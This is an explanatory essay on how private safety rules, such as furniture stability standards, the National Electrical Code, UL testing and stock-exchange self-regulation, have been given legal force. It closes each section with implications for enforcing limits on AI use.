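# How private safety restrictions have become public law, and what this implies for limits on AI use

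## How a private safety rule can become law

Many of the safety rules that now bind companies began outside government. A standards body, trade association or group of scientists wrote them for its own members, and a legislature, agency or court later gave them legal force. A recent American example concerns dressers, which can topple onto children who climb them. For years, some furniture makers followed a voluntary stability standard from ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical specifications, and others did not. In December 2022 Congress passed the STURDY Act (Stop Tip-overs of Unstable, Risky Dressers on Youth). It told the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for the safety of household goods, to make ASTM's latest version mandatory if it met a list of criteria. The agency decided that it did, and under CPSC's *Safety Standard for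 Clothing Storage Units* (2023), dressers made after 1 September 2023 must comply with the ASTM text.

Until that date the dresser standard was a private restriction, meaning a safety rule that a company, an industry body or a group of scientists sets without being legally required to. It became law through a handoff, in which all or part of a private restriction becomes a rule that a public authority can enforce. A handoff matters most for holdouts, the firms or people who do not follow the restriction their peers accept.

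Some private restrictions bind the customer instead of the maker. A usage limit is a supplier's rule about what customers may do with its product, set by contract, published policy or a technical block. For example, an AI company might forbid customers to use its model to track individuals. If the customer is a police force or an army, the public authority that could turn the limit into law may also be the party that the limit restrains.

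### The legal routes

The simplest route is incorporation by reference, in which a law or regulation makes a privately written text binding by citing it, without reprinting it. States and cities give the National Electrical Code legal force this way. Drawing on a government database, Bremer (2022) reports more than 17,000 such incorporations in federal regulations.

Federal regulations by default adopt a fixed edition of a private standard. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an incorporation covers only the edition that the government approved, so later revisions have no legal effect. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, must publish a notice before it can enforce any other edition. This lets the government decide which edition is law, but the law becomes outdated as the industry revises its standard.

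In 2008, Congress made ASTM's toy standard mandatory and set a process for adopting later revisions. According to CPSC's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024), ASTM notifies the agency of each revision, which becomes law 180 days later unless the agency finds within 90 days that it does not improve safety. ASTM gave notice of one revision on 23 October 2023, and it became binding on 20 April 2024. In 2017, the agency used its power to object to reject a clause that in effect exempted push and pull toys from an 85-decibel noise limit. The clause had entered the ASTM text without a ballot of the members.

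Supervised delegation goes further, because the private body keeps writing the rules and also enforces them. Such a body is called a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), and a public agency normally supervises it. The best known is FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. A newer one is the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation that proposes national rules on doping and racetrack safety and helps enforce them under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency.

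A government can also make the rule a condition of its funding or its purchases. The penalty for breaking a funding condition is losing the funds, and the NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA bind American laboratories in this way. In procurement, the government buys only from suppliers who follow a given standard. These conditions don't bind a firm that seeks neither funding nor contracts from the government.

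Legislators may instead write the rule into the statute in their own words, so that it stays in force even if the private body later changes its version. The STURDY Act does this in part. Congress based the required warning labels on ASTM's existing ones but wrote its own stability criteria, including tests that simulate a child of up to 60 pounds and account for carpet, loaded drawers and several drawers open at once. However, the legislature must pass another act to change the wording.

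A law can also hold a company to its published promises without dictating what they contain. California's 2025 statute on frontier AI works partly this way, since it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Section 5 of the FTC Act, which is older and more general, bars unfair and deceptive business practices. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* defines deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" here means likely to affect the consumer's choice. A company that advertises a safeguard it does not operate can meet this test for deception even if no law required the safeguard.

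The FTC developed this use of Section 5 on website privacy policies. By the early 2000s almost all of the top 100 commercial sites posted one, and the FTC's *Enforcing Privacy Promises* describes cases the agency had brought against companies for breaking theirs. The weakness of this route is that Section 5 does not require anyone to make a promise. A firm that says nothing about safety therefore runs less risk under it than one that says a great deal, and a cautious lawyer will advise vague wording.

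The promise can also be implied. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which an AI company that distorts its system's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends could be deceiving customers, because the conduct may contradict what the company has stated or implied about the system's usefulness. The agency has also begun to investigate AI safety itself, as ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported on 30 September. Two weeks later Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the FTC had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI over recent safety incidents. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a summary of the early coverage, reported that the inquiry concerns alleged unfair or deceptive acts, but the FTC had not publicly described the conduct at issue. It is therefore unclear whether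 the agency will treat the companies' published safety commitments as enforceable promises.

The last route is through the courts and needs no new statute. Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and judges and juries often look to industry standards to decide what that care required. Departing from the standard counts against the defendant and complying with it counts in the defendant's favour, but neither usually settles the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most other tug owners did not supply radios either, but the court reasoned that a whole industry may lag behind what prudence requires. A negligence suit can be brought against a company that never agreed to the standard, but only after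 someone has been harmed and can afford to sue.

### How much power a private body may hold

American constitutional law limits these arrangements through the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars the government from giving a private body unsupervised power over others. The leading case, *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), concerned a statute that bound smaller coal producers to the minimum wages and maximum hours that the largest producers would negotiate with mine workers in their districts. The Supreme Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private persons whose interests might conflict with those of others in the same business. A statute that let the largest AI developers set binding limits for their smaller competitors, with no agency supervising them, would have the same defect.

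Requiring a government agency to approve a private body's proposals removes most of the constitutional objection to private lawmaking. Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces how little supervision the Supreme Court has required. In 1940 the Court upheld an amended coal law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. In 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the challengers complained that the telecommunications regulator rubber-stamped the figures of a private company that administers a subsidy fund. The Court replied that it was enough if the private recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

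A fixed edition is safe by that measure, because an official has approved a known text. Rolling adoption is less clear, because a revision to the toy standard becomes law if the agency does nothing, and it is debatable whether silence counts as approval.

The doctrine still limits enforcement by private bodies. The horseracing authority can open investigations, impose fines and sue without asking the FTC first, and two federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether this is constitutional. The Fifth Circuit found that it was not, reasoning that the FTC's power to reverse a penalty afterwards came too late to help. The Sixth Circuit upheld the scheme, partly because the FTC could use its own rulemaking power to make the authority seek permission before acting. Petitions to the Supreme Court were pending in September 2026, including one from the federal government seeking review of the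 Fifth Circuit's ruling. These constraints are particular to the United States, and the British Parliament, for example, faces no comparable limit on what it may delegate to a private body.

### Pre-emption

Pre-emption means that a higher level of government displaces the rules of a lower one. Some statutes do this expressly. Once a federal consumer product safety standard is in force, no state may keep a rule on the same risk of injury unless that rule is identical or the Commission grants an exemption, so the federal adoption of the dresser standard also blocked stricter state rules. In other cases, an agency or a court infers pre-emption from a conflict between the two sets of rules, which is much more contestable. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the FTC's proposed AI statement treats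 Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as displaced where it conflicts with Section 5. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) objects that the FTC cannot pre-empt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. For a company that dislikes state regulation, a mild federal version of its own private restriction can be worth having solely because it would pre-empt state rules.

### Four tests of a handoff

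Legal force comes in degrees, and four questions help to compare one handoff with another.

- Does the public rule reach holdouts, or only firms that had already agreed to the private one?
- Does it carry a sanction, such as a fine, a ban on sale or the loss of a licence or grant?
- Does anyone update it when the technology or the evidence changes?
- Does it answer to the public? People outside the industry should be able to read the rule, object to it, and hold some official responsible for it.

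A private rule can become law in a way that passes some of these tests and fails others. For example, the FTC can use its deception power to sanction a company that breaks its safety promises, but not one that made no promises. A law that adopts a fixed edition of a private standard binds everyone, but it becomes outdated.

The dresser standard is good at binding holdouts because it covers imports as well as American products, although it exempts units that weigh less than 30 pounds or hold less than 3.2 cubic feet. Violations carry sanctions under federal product-safety law, and manufacturers must certify that they comply. Updating the standard is slower because the agency may add its own requirements only after December 2027, although the STURDY Act has a procedure for ASTM's revisions.

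The process was only partly answerable to the public. Elected legislators wrote the criteria, and named officials voted on the result. But the agency skipped the usual round of public comment, reasoning that comments could not change a rule the statute now required it to adopt. Anyone can read the ASTM text free on the organisation's website, but must pay for any copy that isn't read-only. That is better than the arrangement Bremer describes as common, in which the binding text is kept in a private, copyrighted collection.

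None of the four tests measures whether the rule is a good one. The ASTM standard replaced a stricter dresser rule that the agency had already issued and that was due to take effect in May 2023. Richard Trumka, the only one of four commissioners to vote against the change, wrote in a dissent published by CPSC (2023) that the industry had written the new rule for itself. He also objected that the standard splits the hazards among separate tests. One test opens every drawer, loaded with simulated clothing; another pulls on the unit with a force of 10 pounds; a third puts 60 pounds on the edge of an open drawer while a block tilts the dresser forward as carpet would. In a real accident, a child is climbing a dresser with full drawers on a carpeted floor. Trumka reported that, under those combined conditions, agency staff judged that the rule would protect none of the six-year-olds of typical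 weight and only 10% of the four-year-olds. He expected at least one additional death a year. In announcing the vote, CPSC (2023) counted 199 children killed by falling dressers between January 2000 and April 2022, or about nine a year.

Another commissioner, Boyle, took a narrower view of the agency's job in *Statement on Mandatory Safety Standards for Clothing Storage Units*. She had voted for the agency's own rule and had not expected the new statute, but Congress had issued new directions and the agency had to follow them. Staff had explained how the Commission "could reasonably conclude" that the ASTM tests met the statute. That wording supports a legal finding but is much weaker than an engineer's endorsement. In June 2022, staff had called the proposed ASTM tests inadequate.

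How much protection children lost depends on what would have happened otherwise. The furniture makers' association had asked a court to throw out the agency's rule, as Alabama Public Radio (2023) reported, and if the court had done so, the rule would have protected nobody. The association had already spent the summer negotiating the STURDY compromise with consumer and parents' groups before the agency approved its rule in October 2022, according to Woodworking Network's *ASTM updates voluntary stability standard clothing storage furniture*. One of those groups, Parents Against Tip-overs, urged the agency to adopt the resulting ASTM standard because it would make dressers much more stable than those historically on sale. That claim and Trumka's can both be true, because the parents were comparing the standard with the furniture already in shops, while he was comparing it with a stricter rule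 that was still being challenged in court.

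## Electrical safety: private codes adopted by reference

The federal government adopted ASTM's dresser standard in a single vote, but American electrical rules became law one city or state at a time. Insurance companies were the first to enforce the electrical rules.

### Insurers as the first enforcers

Fire insurers paid for the buildings that faulty wiring burned down, so they had a financial interest in how electricians worked. In 1882 the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, adopted the wiring rules of New York's insurers. Boston's insurers issued a similar set a month later, according to Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC History and Purpose*.

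Installation rules could not establish whether a particular switch or lamp socket was safe. *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), traces product testing to the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. Miles of wiring ran through buildings faced with jute and plaster, and the insurers considered refusing to cover them. They brought in William Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston, and wrote the policies based partly on his inspections. Merrill's employers in Boston had already rejected his proposal for a testing service, but insurers and some equipment makers in Chicago backed him, and in 1894 he opened the laboratory that became UL. In 1895 it ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

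Fire insurers backed the laboratory, so it looked for fire hazards and had little reason to ask what a material did to the lungs. Its first report, in March 1894, covered an asbestos paper, which Merrill found to be fireproof but useless as an insulating material. UL and other fire experts went on to help make asbestos popular in houses and schools, and it later killed people who had inhaled it.

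By the mid-1890s several wiring codes were in circulation, and the electricity companies wanted a single one. The minutes of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules, held in New York in March 1896, record their complaint. Insurers and electrical companies had drafted joint rules a few years earlier, but the bureau they set up never met again, and the companies had no part in later changes. C. H. Wilmerding, president of the utilities' association, said power companies were often told to throw out large stocks of material that no longer complied.

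The insurers had a reason to compromise too. Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting* quotes one speaker who warned that if high standards made wiring too expensive, people would stop building workshops and there would be no premiums to collect. The organisers sent their draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment.

Delegates from nine associations voted unanimously to recommend the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897. It consisted largely of short commands. For example, electricians had to solder every joint, and generators had to stand in a dry place. The "Inspection Department having jurisdiction," which could mean an insurer's inspectors or a city's, could waive some of the rules in writing.

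A factory owner who wanted insurance had reason to follow the Code even if no statute mentioned it. In 1899 the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies, which insured mills, advised owners to require strict compliance with the Code in every electrical contract. The contract was also to limit the contractor to fittings on the insurers' approved list, which they revised every quarter. The insurers could therefore put pressure on the owner, whose contract bound the electrician. But a landlord who went without insurance could wire a building as he liked, even if it endangered his tenants.

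UL's label put the same pressure on manufacturers. From 1906, a manufacturer whose product passed could attach the label if it let UL's inspectors into its factory to check that later batches matched the sample. About half of the products submitted passed. The number of labels rose from 50 million a year in 1915 to 50 million a month in 1923.

In 1917 UL separated its finances from the insurers' board and began to depend on fees from the manufacturers whose products it judged. UL's own history describes two safeguards. Manufacturers owed the fee whether their products passed or failed, and councils of outside experts, many of them insurance men, had to approve the findings. These safeguards are sensible, though a company's own history will naturally present them favorably. It also helped that manufacturers who found UL too strict had few alternatives.

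### From the committee to the fuse box

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a nonprofit founded in 1896, now publishes the Code and revises it every three years. *Statement of Jim Pauley* (Pauley, 2026), the NFPA president's testimony to a House subcommittee, describes the process. Volunteers from industry, government, universities and the public sit on technical committees, which review suggestions from anyone, debate them in open meetings and vote on the text. A revision usually takes two years or more.

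A new edition becomes law in a state or city only when that government adopts it by statute, ordinance or regulation, often with the option to amend it first. Because each government adopts separately, neighbouring states can enforce different editions. The Housing Affordability Institute's *Writing Better Building Codes*, which cites concerns about the 2020 edition, argues that governments should take more time to study whether each change is needed and works.

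Once a government adopts a private code, public inspectors can enforce it. An electrician typically takes out a permit, and an inspector checks the wiring before the walls are closed up and again when the job is finished. The inspector can refuse to approve work that does not comply. Enforcement therefore extends to landlords without insurance, over whom insurers had no leverage.

An inspector can check the size of a wire but cannot tell by looking whether a circuit breaker will trip, so the inspector relies on a listing mark, which shows that a laboratory has tested samples of the product and put it on a published list. The laboratories in turn rely on the Code. The Supreme Court found in 1988 that UL would not normally list an electrical product that failed to meet the Code, that many insurers would not cover buildings that departed from it, and that many contractors would not use products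 outside it. An NFPA vote could therefore shut a product out of much of the market before any government acted.

### The vote on plastic conduit

Conduit is the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. In 1980 almost all of it was steel. Indian Head, which had begun to sell plastic conduit, proposed that the 1981 Code also approve its product. The company said plastic was more pliable, cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits. Plastic also raised a genuine safety question, because it might burn and give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. An NFPA panel approved the proposal, which then needed only a simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting.

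Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, and others in the steel business decided to pack the meeting. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), they recruited 230 new members, and Allied alone recruited 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. They spent more than $100,000 on memberships, registration and attendance. Group leaders told the recruits where to sit and directed their votes with walkie-talkies and hand signals. None of the recruits spoke in the debate, and few had the technical papers needed to follow it.

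The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, the other voters supported plastic conduit by 390 to 164. Indian Head appealed to the NFPA's board, which replied that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not violated them.

Indian Head then sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million in lost profits, which the law triples. Allied claimed the immunity that companies have when they lobby the government, even for laws that would hurt their competitors. It argued that influencing the NFPA was the most effective way to influence legislation, because so many states and cities adopted the Code unchanged.

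The Court accepted that this argument had some force but rejected it by seven votes to two. No government had given the NFPA official authority, and some of those who voted on its standards stood to gain from keeping competitors out. Antitrust law allows competitors to write standards together only on the expectation that they will do so impartially. Obeying the association's rules was no defence if those rules failed to prevent bias.

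The ruling makes packing a meeting expensive, but the protection it gives is limited. The damages covered only the harm that exclusion from the Code itself caused in the market, not the harm caused by laws that adopted the Code. The jury also found that Allied sincerely believed, at least in part, that plastic conduit was unsafe, so a judge can't simply separate honest engineers from self-interested sellers. The remedy was also slow, and the 1984 Code already allowed plastic conduit in buildings of fewer than three storeys by the time the Court ruled. Indian Head could sue over its lost profits, but a householder who paid a little more for steel conduit was unlikely to go to court.

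### OSHA's first rulebook

States and cities usually adopt one code at a time, but when Congress created OSHA in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, it wanted the new agency to start with a full set of rules. Section 6(a) of the Act gave OSHA two years to turn "national consensus standards" into federal law without the notice and public comment that rulemaking normally requires. To qualify, a standard had to come from a recognised body whose procedures gave affected people a chance to express their views and reach substantial agreement. Congress in effect accepted the private committee's debate as a substitute for public comment. OSHA used this power in 1971 to adopt many private standards, including the National Electrical Code.

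Many committees had written their standards as advice, saying that employers "should" do something. An employer who did not object to a recommendation might have fought hard against a rule that carried fines. OSHA changed "should" to "shall" in places, but in *Usery v. Kennecott Copper* (1977) a federal appeals court refused to enforce one such rule, because section 6(a) let the agency adopt a consensus standard but not rewrite it without ordinary rulemaking. Where OSHA kept "should", employers could argue that the provision imposed no duty. In 1984 OSHA repealed a large group of these advisory provisions.

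Mass adoption also made it hard to tell who had written the law. OSHA took its early limit on benzene, which causes leukaemia, from a private standard of 10 parts per million. The Regulatory Review's *Private Standards and the Benzene Case* (2022) notes that the Supreme Court's opinion on OSHA's attempt to tighten the limit did not explain where such standards come from. Justice Stevens credited the figure to the American National Standards Institute, which does not itself develop standards. If a Supreme Court justice could misidentify the source, a factory worker who wanted to object to the limit had little chance of finding the committee that set it.

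OSHA's rules created a similar problem in product testing by giving two private organisations a legal advantage over every competitor. The rules required laboratory approval for many kinds of workplace equipment and for years named UL and Factory Mutual, the insurers' laboratory, as the bodies whose approval counted. In 1988 OSHA opened the work to any laboratory that could show it was competent and independent of the manufacturers whose products it tested. The agency recognises each laboratory for particular test standards and audits its work.

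Many of the rival laboratories still test products against standards that UL wrote. Competition can make testing cheaper and faster, but it also lets a manufacturer switch laboratories if one is too strict. UL's near-monopoly used to limit that option, so OSHA's audits now have to help keep testing strict.

### UL 325 and garage doors

In 1990 Congress passed a law addressing a single hazard, automatic garage doors that could come down on a child and keep pushing. CPSC's *Garage Door Operators/Gate Operators* (2004) counts 62 deaths, about four a year, and 49 injuries among children under 15 between March 1982 and November 1996. Because the report doesn't separate cases before the law from those after it, the figures show that the hazard was real but not how much the law reduced it.

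UL already had a standard for door openers, UL 325, with requirements to prevent entrapment. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 1990 made the 1988 version of those requirements binding on every automatic residential opener manufactured from 1 January 1991. The law did not apply to openers already in people's garages.

The rule requires the opener to sense when a closing door has hit something and reverse the door. A second device must guard against entrapment if the first protection fails. This is commonly a light beam across the doorway or a pressure-sensitive strip on the door's edge. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2024) sets out tests for the beam and the strip. At room temperature, the strip must respond to a force of 15 pounds or less. If it will be exposed to outdoor temperatures, it must also respond to 40 pounds or less at minus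 35 degrees Celsius. It must then survive 30,000 presses. To test the beam, the tester swings a rod just under two inches thick through it like a pendulum.

Congress also required UL to notify the Commission whenever it revises the entrapment requirements. Each revision becomes part of the federal rule unless the Commission objects within 30 days that the revision does not serve the law's purposes. Congress later used the same rolling adoption for toys, but allowed 90 days for review.

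This process can fail if UL does not notify the Commission of a revision. UL revised the standard in 2019 and again in 2020 without doing so. It reported those changes only in May 2023, together with a third revision. The Commission approved all of them on 13 June and set the text of the federal regulation to change on 13 May 2024. The delay probably did no great harm, because the revisions mostly added steps to existing tests and tidied the wording. But the private and federal standards differed for almost four years, under a law that Congress had designed to keep them aligned.

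The 30-day limit matters less because the agency can learn what UL is planning before the notice arrives. In 2004, CPSC staff were taking part in the UL panel that writes the standard. They had found several cases of children trapped under partly open doors, and they gave the panel their investigations and pressed it for a change. Staff who take part in drafting can influence the text while it is still easy to change, but they may later find it awkward to recommend a veto of text they helped write.

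The garage-door law gives states more freedom than the dresser law does. It overrides state labelling rules and any state rule that gives less protection than the federal one, but states can still require more protection.

### Who owns a standard once it is law

CPSC wrote out the garage-door requirements in its own regulations, where anyone can read and copy them. When a government only cites a standard, the private body that wrote it usually claims copyright in the text and sells it. American courts have disagreed for thirty years about whether such a body can stop others from publishing a standard that has become law.

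Peter Veeck posted the building codes of two Texas towns on his non-commercial website. The towns had adopted a model code, and the organisation that wrote it told him to stop. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), the Fifth Circuit ruled for Veeck, with six judges dissenting. The court held that the model code became law when the towns adopted it, and therefore belonged to the public.

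Two other appeals courts had reached the opposite conclusion in the 1990s. Congressional Research Service's *Copyright in Standards Incorporated by Reference into Law* (2025) explains that one of them, in a case about a used-car price guide, feared that ending the copyright would amount to the government taking private property without payment. Other judges have answered that this is an odd complaint from organisations that urge governments to adopt their work.

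In more recent cases, courts have mostly assumed or held that the standards body keeps its copyright, and have asked whether copying the standard is fair use, an exception that permits some copying without a licence. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the harm to the owner's market.

ASTM and other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit, in 2013 after it put thousands of standards online. A trial court ruled that posting 184 of the 217 standards still in dispute was fair use, including every one that a law had incorporated word for word. The D.C. Circuit affirmed in 2023. It reasoned from common sense that free copies would probably reduce sales, but found the evidence of actual losses inconclusive.

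The next defendant was UpCodes, a start-up that offers building codes free to anyone with an account and charges for extra tools. In 2024 it posted ten ASTM standards for steel and aluminium that are part of the building code in force in Philadelphia and elsewhere. On 7 April 2026 the Third Circuit refused to order UpCodes to take them down while the case continues. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), the court reasoned that ASTM publishes standards to tell industry about best practice, whereas UpCodes publishes them to tell people what the law is and could not do that without copying the whole text. Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications*, written from the rights-holders' side, objects that the court mistook the company's stated mission for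 the actual purpose of the copying.

The ruling is provisional, and it is still unclear how much money ASTM stands to lose. LawNext's *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely* (2026) reports that ASTM earns about 70% of its revenue from selling standards, but nobody showed the court how much of that comes from standards that are part of the law. ASTM had also replaced nine of the ten standards in the case with newer versions, so a builder who wanted current practice would still have to buy the new ones. Slow adoption by governments therefore protects ASTM's sales. If cities adopted each edition as soon as it appeared, the free legal text would be the same as the one on sale, and ASTM would have a much stronger claim of harm.

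The standards bodies argue that somebody has to pay for developing standards. Pauley says that the NFPA takes no money from the industries its standards affect, and that sales of its codes pay for technical staff, editors and hundreds of meetings a year. If that income disappeared, taxpayers or the regulated companies would have to replace it, and if the companies did, they would be financing their own rules. The NFPA lets anyone read its incorporated standards online for free, and a paid copy of the 900-page electrical code costs less than $170. Pauley adds that no one in the lawsuits has ever identified a member of the public who suffered because a standard was unavailable.

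EFF (2026) replies that the codes are written by volunteers and government employees, who do not need copyright as an incentive. That is a good answer about drafting, but it does not explain how to pay for staff and meetings. Its stronger argument is that people need to do more with the law than read it. Journalists and researchers need to search, quote and compare legal texts, and a small firm may need to give its workers the page that applies to them. A read-only page on the publisher's website helps little with these tasks.

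I find the funding argument plausible but unproven.

 The standards bodies have had since 2013 to document lost sales, and two appeals courts have found their evidence thin.

Congress has considered settling the matter through the Pro Codes Act, which would let a standard keep its copyright after a government adopts it if the publisher makes it free to read online. The publisher would not have to allow printing or downloading and could require readers to accept its terms before reading. In July 2024, a version of the bill fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed under the procedure the House used. Supporters reintroduced it in the House in 2025, and the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cornyn, colleagues introduce Pro Codes Act* (2026) announced a Senate version in March 2026.

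The standards bodies disagree about the bill. At the House hearing in April 2026, the NFPA supported it, while ASME (2026), the mechanical engineers' society, testified that it would force nonprofits to give away their work. The bill might change less than either side expects. The courts that ruled for Public.Resource.Org and UpCodes did not deny that the standards were under copyright, so a law confirming the copyright would not by itself make the two organizations' copying illegal. It could still help the publishers indirectly, because a judge may see less need for an unofficial copy when the official one is free to read.

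## American stock exchanges and brokers: private regulators under public supervision

Private committees wrote the electrical code, but cities and states sent their own inspectors to enforce it. For stockbrokers, Congress left enforcement to private organisations too. Since the 1930s, self-regulatory organisations (SROs) have written many of the rules that brokers follow, inspected brokers' books and expelled offenders, supervised by the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

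### What the New York Stock Exchange policed

The New York Stock Exchange dates from 1792, when 24 brokers agreed to charge customers a minimum commission and to favour one another in their dealings. It became a private club whose members paid for the right to trade there. Its committees could fine, suspend or expel a member for breaking a contract, undercutting the minimum commission or trading dishonestly. They also required companies that wanted to list their shares on the Exchange to publish some financial information.

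Many of these rules protected brokers from each other. Investors gained from dealing with brokers who honoured their contracts, but had to pay the fixed minimum commission.

Between September 1929 and July 1932 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large companies' shares, lost almost nine-tenths of its value. The Senate banking committee opened hearings in 1932, and from early 1933 its lawyer, Ferdinand Pecora, questioned brokers and bankers about their trading during the boom. The hearings showed that members of the Exchange had run pools, in which a group of traders bought and sold a share heavily to make it look popular, then sold out to the public at a higher price. In March 1929 a pool in Radio Corporation of America shares made almost $5 million in just over a week. The firm that managed the pool was also the Exchange's specialist in those shares, responsible for keeping trading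 in them orderly. The Exchange forbade fictitious sales, but it tolerated pools because their trades were real.

### The bargain of 1934 and 1938

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 made this kind of manipulation illegal and created the SEC, but it left the exchanges to discipline their own members. Each exchange had to register with the SEC, file its rules, and agree to enforce both those rules and the Act. The SEC could suspend or withdraw the registration of an exchange that failed to do so. It could also change an exchange's rules on certain subjects, including commission rates, if the exchange refused a request to change them.

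William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC from 1937 to 1939, wanted the exchanges to take the lead in regulating themselves and compared the government's power to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. In March 1938 the New York Stock Exchange expelled its former president, Richard Whitney, who had led its resistance to federal regulation. He had stolen from clients and from a fund for the families of dead members. The scandal weakened the members who still opposed reform, and the Exchange hired its first salaried president and gave the public a few seats on its board.

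The 1934 Act did little about brokers who traded "over the counter", meaning directly with one another by telephone instead of on an exchange. Thousands of them worked across the country, and the SEC would have needed a much larger staff to inspect them all. The Maloney Act of 1938 let associations of these brokers register as SROs, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939. Its rule changes took effect 30 days after filing unless the SEC disapproved them. A broker whom the NASD punished could appeal to the SEC, and the appeal automatically suspended the penalty.

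Brokers accepted this arrangement partly because they expected the SEC to regulate them directly otherwise. The Act also gave them a commercial reason to join by allowing the NASD to forbid its members to offer non-members better terms than they offered the public. For example, if a firm selling a company's new shares charged the public $20 a share and other dealers $19.50, an NASD member could buy at $19.50 and resell at $20, while a non-member had to pay $20 and could make no profit on the sale.

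Competitors who agreed on such terms privately would have risked an antitrust suit, as the steel-conduit makers did when they packed the NFPA's meeting. The Maloney Act protected the brokers by overriding other federal laws that conflicted with it. Until 1983, a broker could still refuse to join and trade at a disadvantage. That year Congress required almost every firm that deals with the public to belong to a registered association, which in practice meant the NASD.

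### The 1975 amendments

For its first four decades the SEC had few ways to punish an SRO. According to the SEC's *Report Pursuant to Section 21(a)* (1996), it could generally only end the SRO's registration or use its rulemaking power, so it rarely acted. In 1966 it moved to withdraw the registration of the San Francisco Mining Exchange for repeatedly failing to enforce the law, but it could hardly threaten to close the New York Stock Exchange over a lapse in disciplining its members.

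The SEC was also slow to use the powers it had. It had been able to change commission rates since 1934, but the fixed commissions that brokers first agreed on in 1792 lasted until an SEC rule ended them on 1 May 1975.

A month later, Congress passed the Securities Acts Amendments of 1975. An SRO now has to file each proposed rule change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. Most changes need the SEC's approval before they take effect, but minor ones can take effect on filing. Since 2010 a proposal has counted as approved if the SEC misses its deadline, much like a revision to the toy standard. The SEC can also add or delete SRO rules on its own initiative. If an SRO fails to enforce its rules, the SEC can censure it or restrict its activities without closing it.

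Under the amendments, an appeal to the SEC no longer automatically suspended a penalty, so a brokerage firm could lose its livelihood before any public official had looked at the case.

### The missing odd eighths

The SEC's new powers did not ensure that it watched the markets closely. Two finance professors used price data to expose the worst failure of this system.

Nasdaq, an electronic stock market, opened in 1971 at the SEC's request. Congressional Research Service's *Nasdaq's Pursuit of Exchange Status and an Initial Public Offering* explains that the NASD both owned Nasdaq and regulated it. Dealers called market makers each quoted a price at which they would buy a share and a higher price at which they would sell it. Customers with small orders usually bought at the lowest selling price any dealer quoted and sold at the highest buying price, so the gap between those two prices, called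 the inside spread, was a cost to them.

Dealers quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and found almost no odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜, in 70 of them, including Apple Computer. The inside spread in those 70 stocks therefore could not fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes would lose at least $250, compared with $125 if the spread had been one eighth.

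Many dealers competed in each stock, so at least one would be expected to offer a slightly better price to attract business. Christie and Schultz found that differences in trading activity and other likely influences on spreads did not explain why none did, which suggested that the dealers were tacitly colluding.

Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, replied that economic differences between the stocks explained the pattern without any collusion. Stocks that leave Nasdaq provide one test of this explanation. *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes* (1997) followed 472 stocks that moved to the New York or American exchange, of which 239 had had almost no odd-eighth quotes in the 60 days before the move. Spreads on those 239 narrowed sharply as soon as the stocks moved, while spreads on the stocks that had used odd eighths did not. If the 239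 had simply been more expensive to trade, their spreads should have stayed wide.

The SEC could go further than the academics because it could demand evidence. Its staff reviewed thousands of hours of dealers' taped telephone calls and took testimony from traders, who described a convention that dealers should quote a stock only in quarters of a dollar if their own buying and selling prices for it were typically 75 cents or more apart. Quotes for more than 80% of the domestic stocks in Nasdaq's main tier followed the convention before May 1994. Senior traders taught it to junior ones. Dealers who broke it could expect harassing telephone calls, and other dealers sometimes refused to trade with them.

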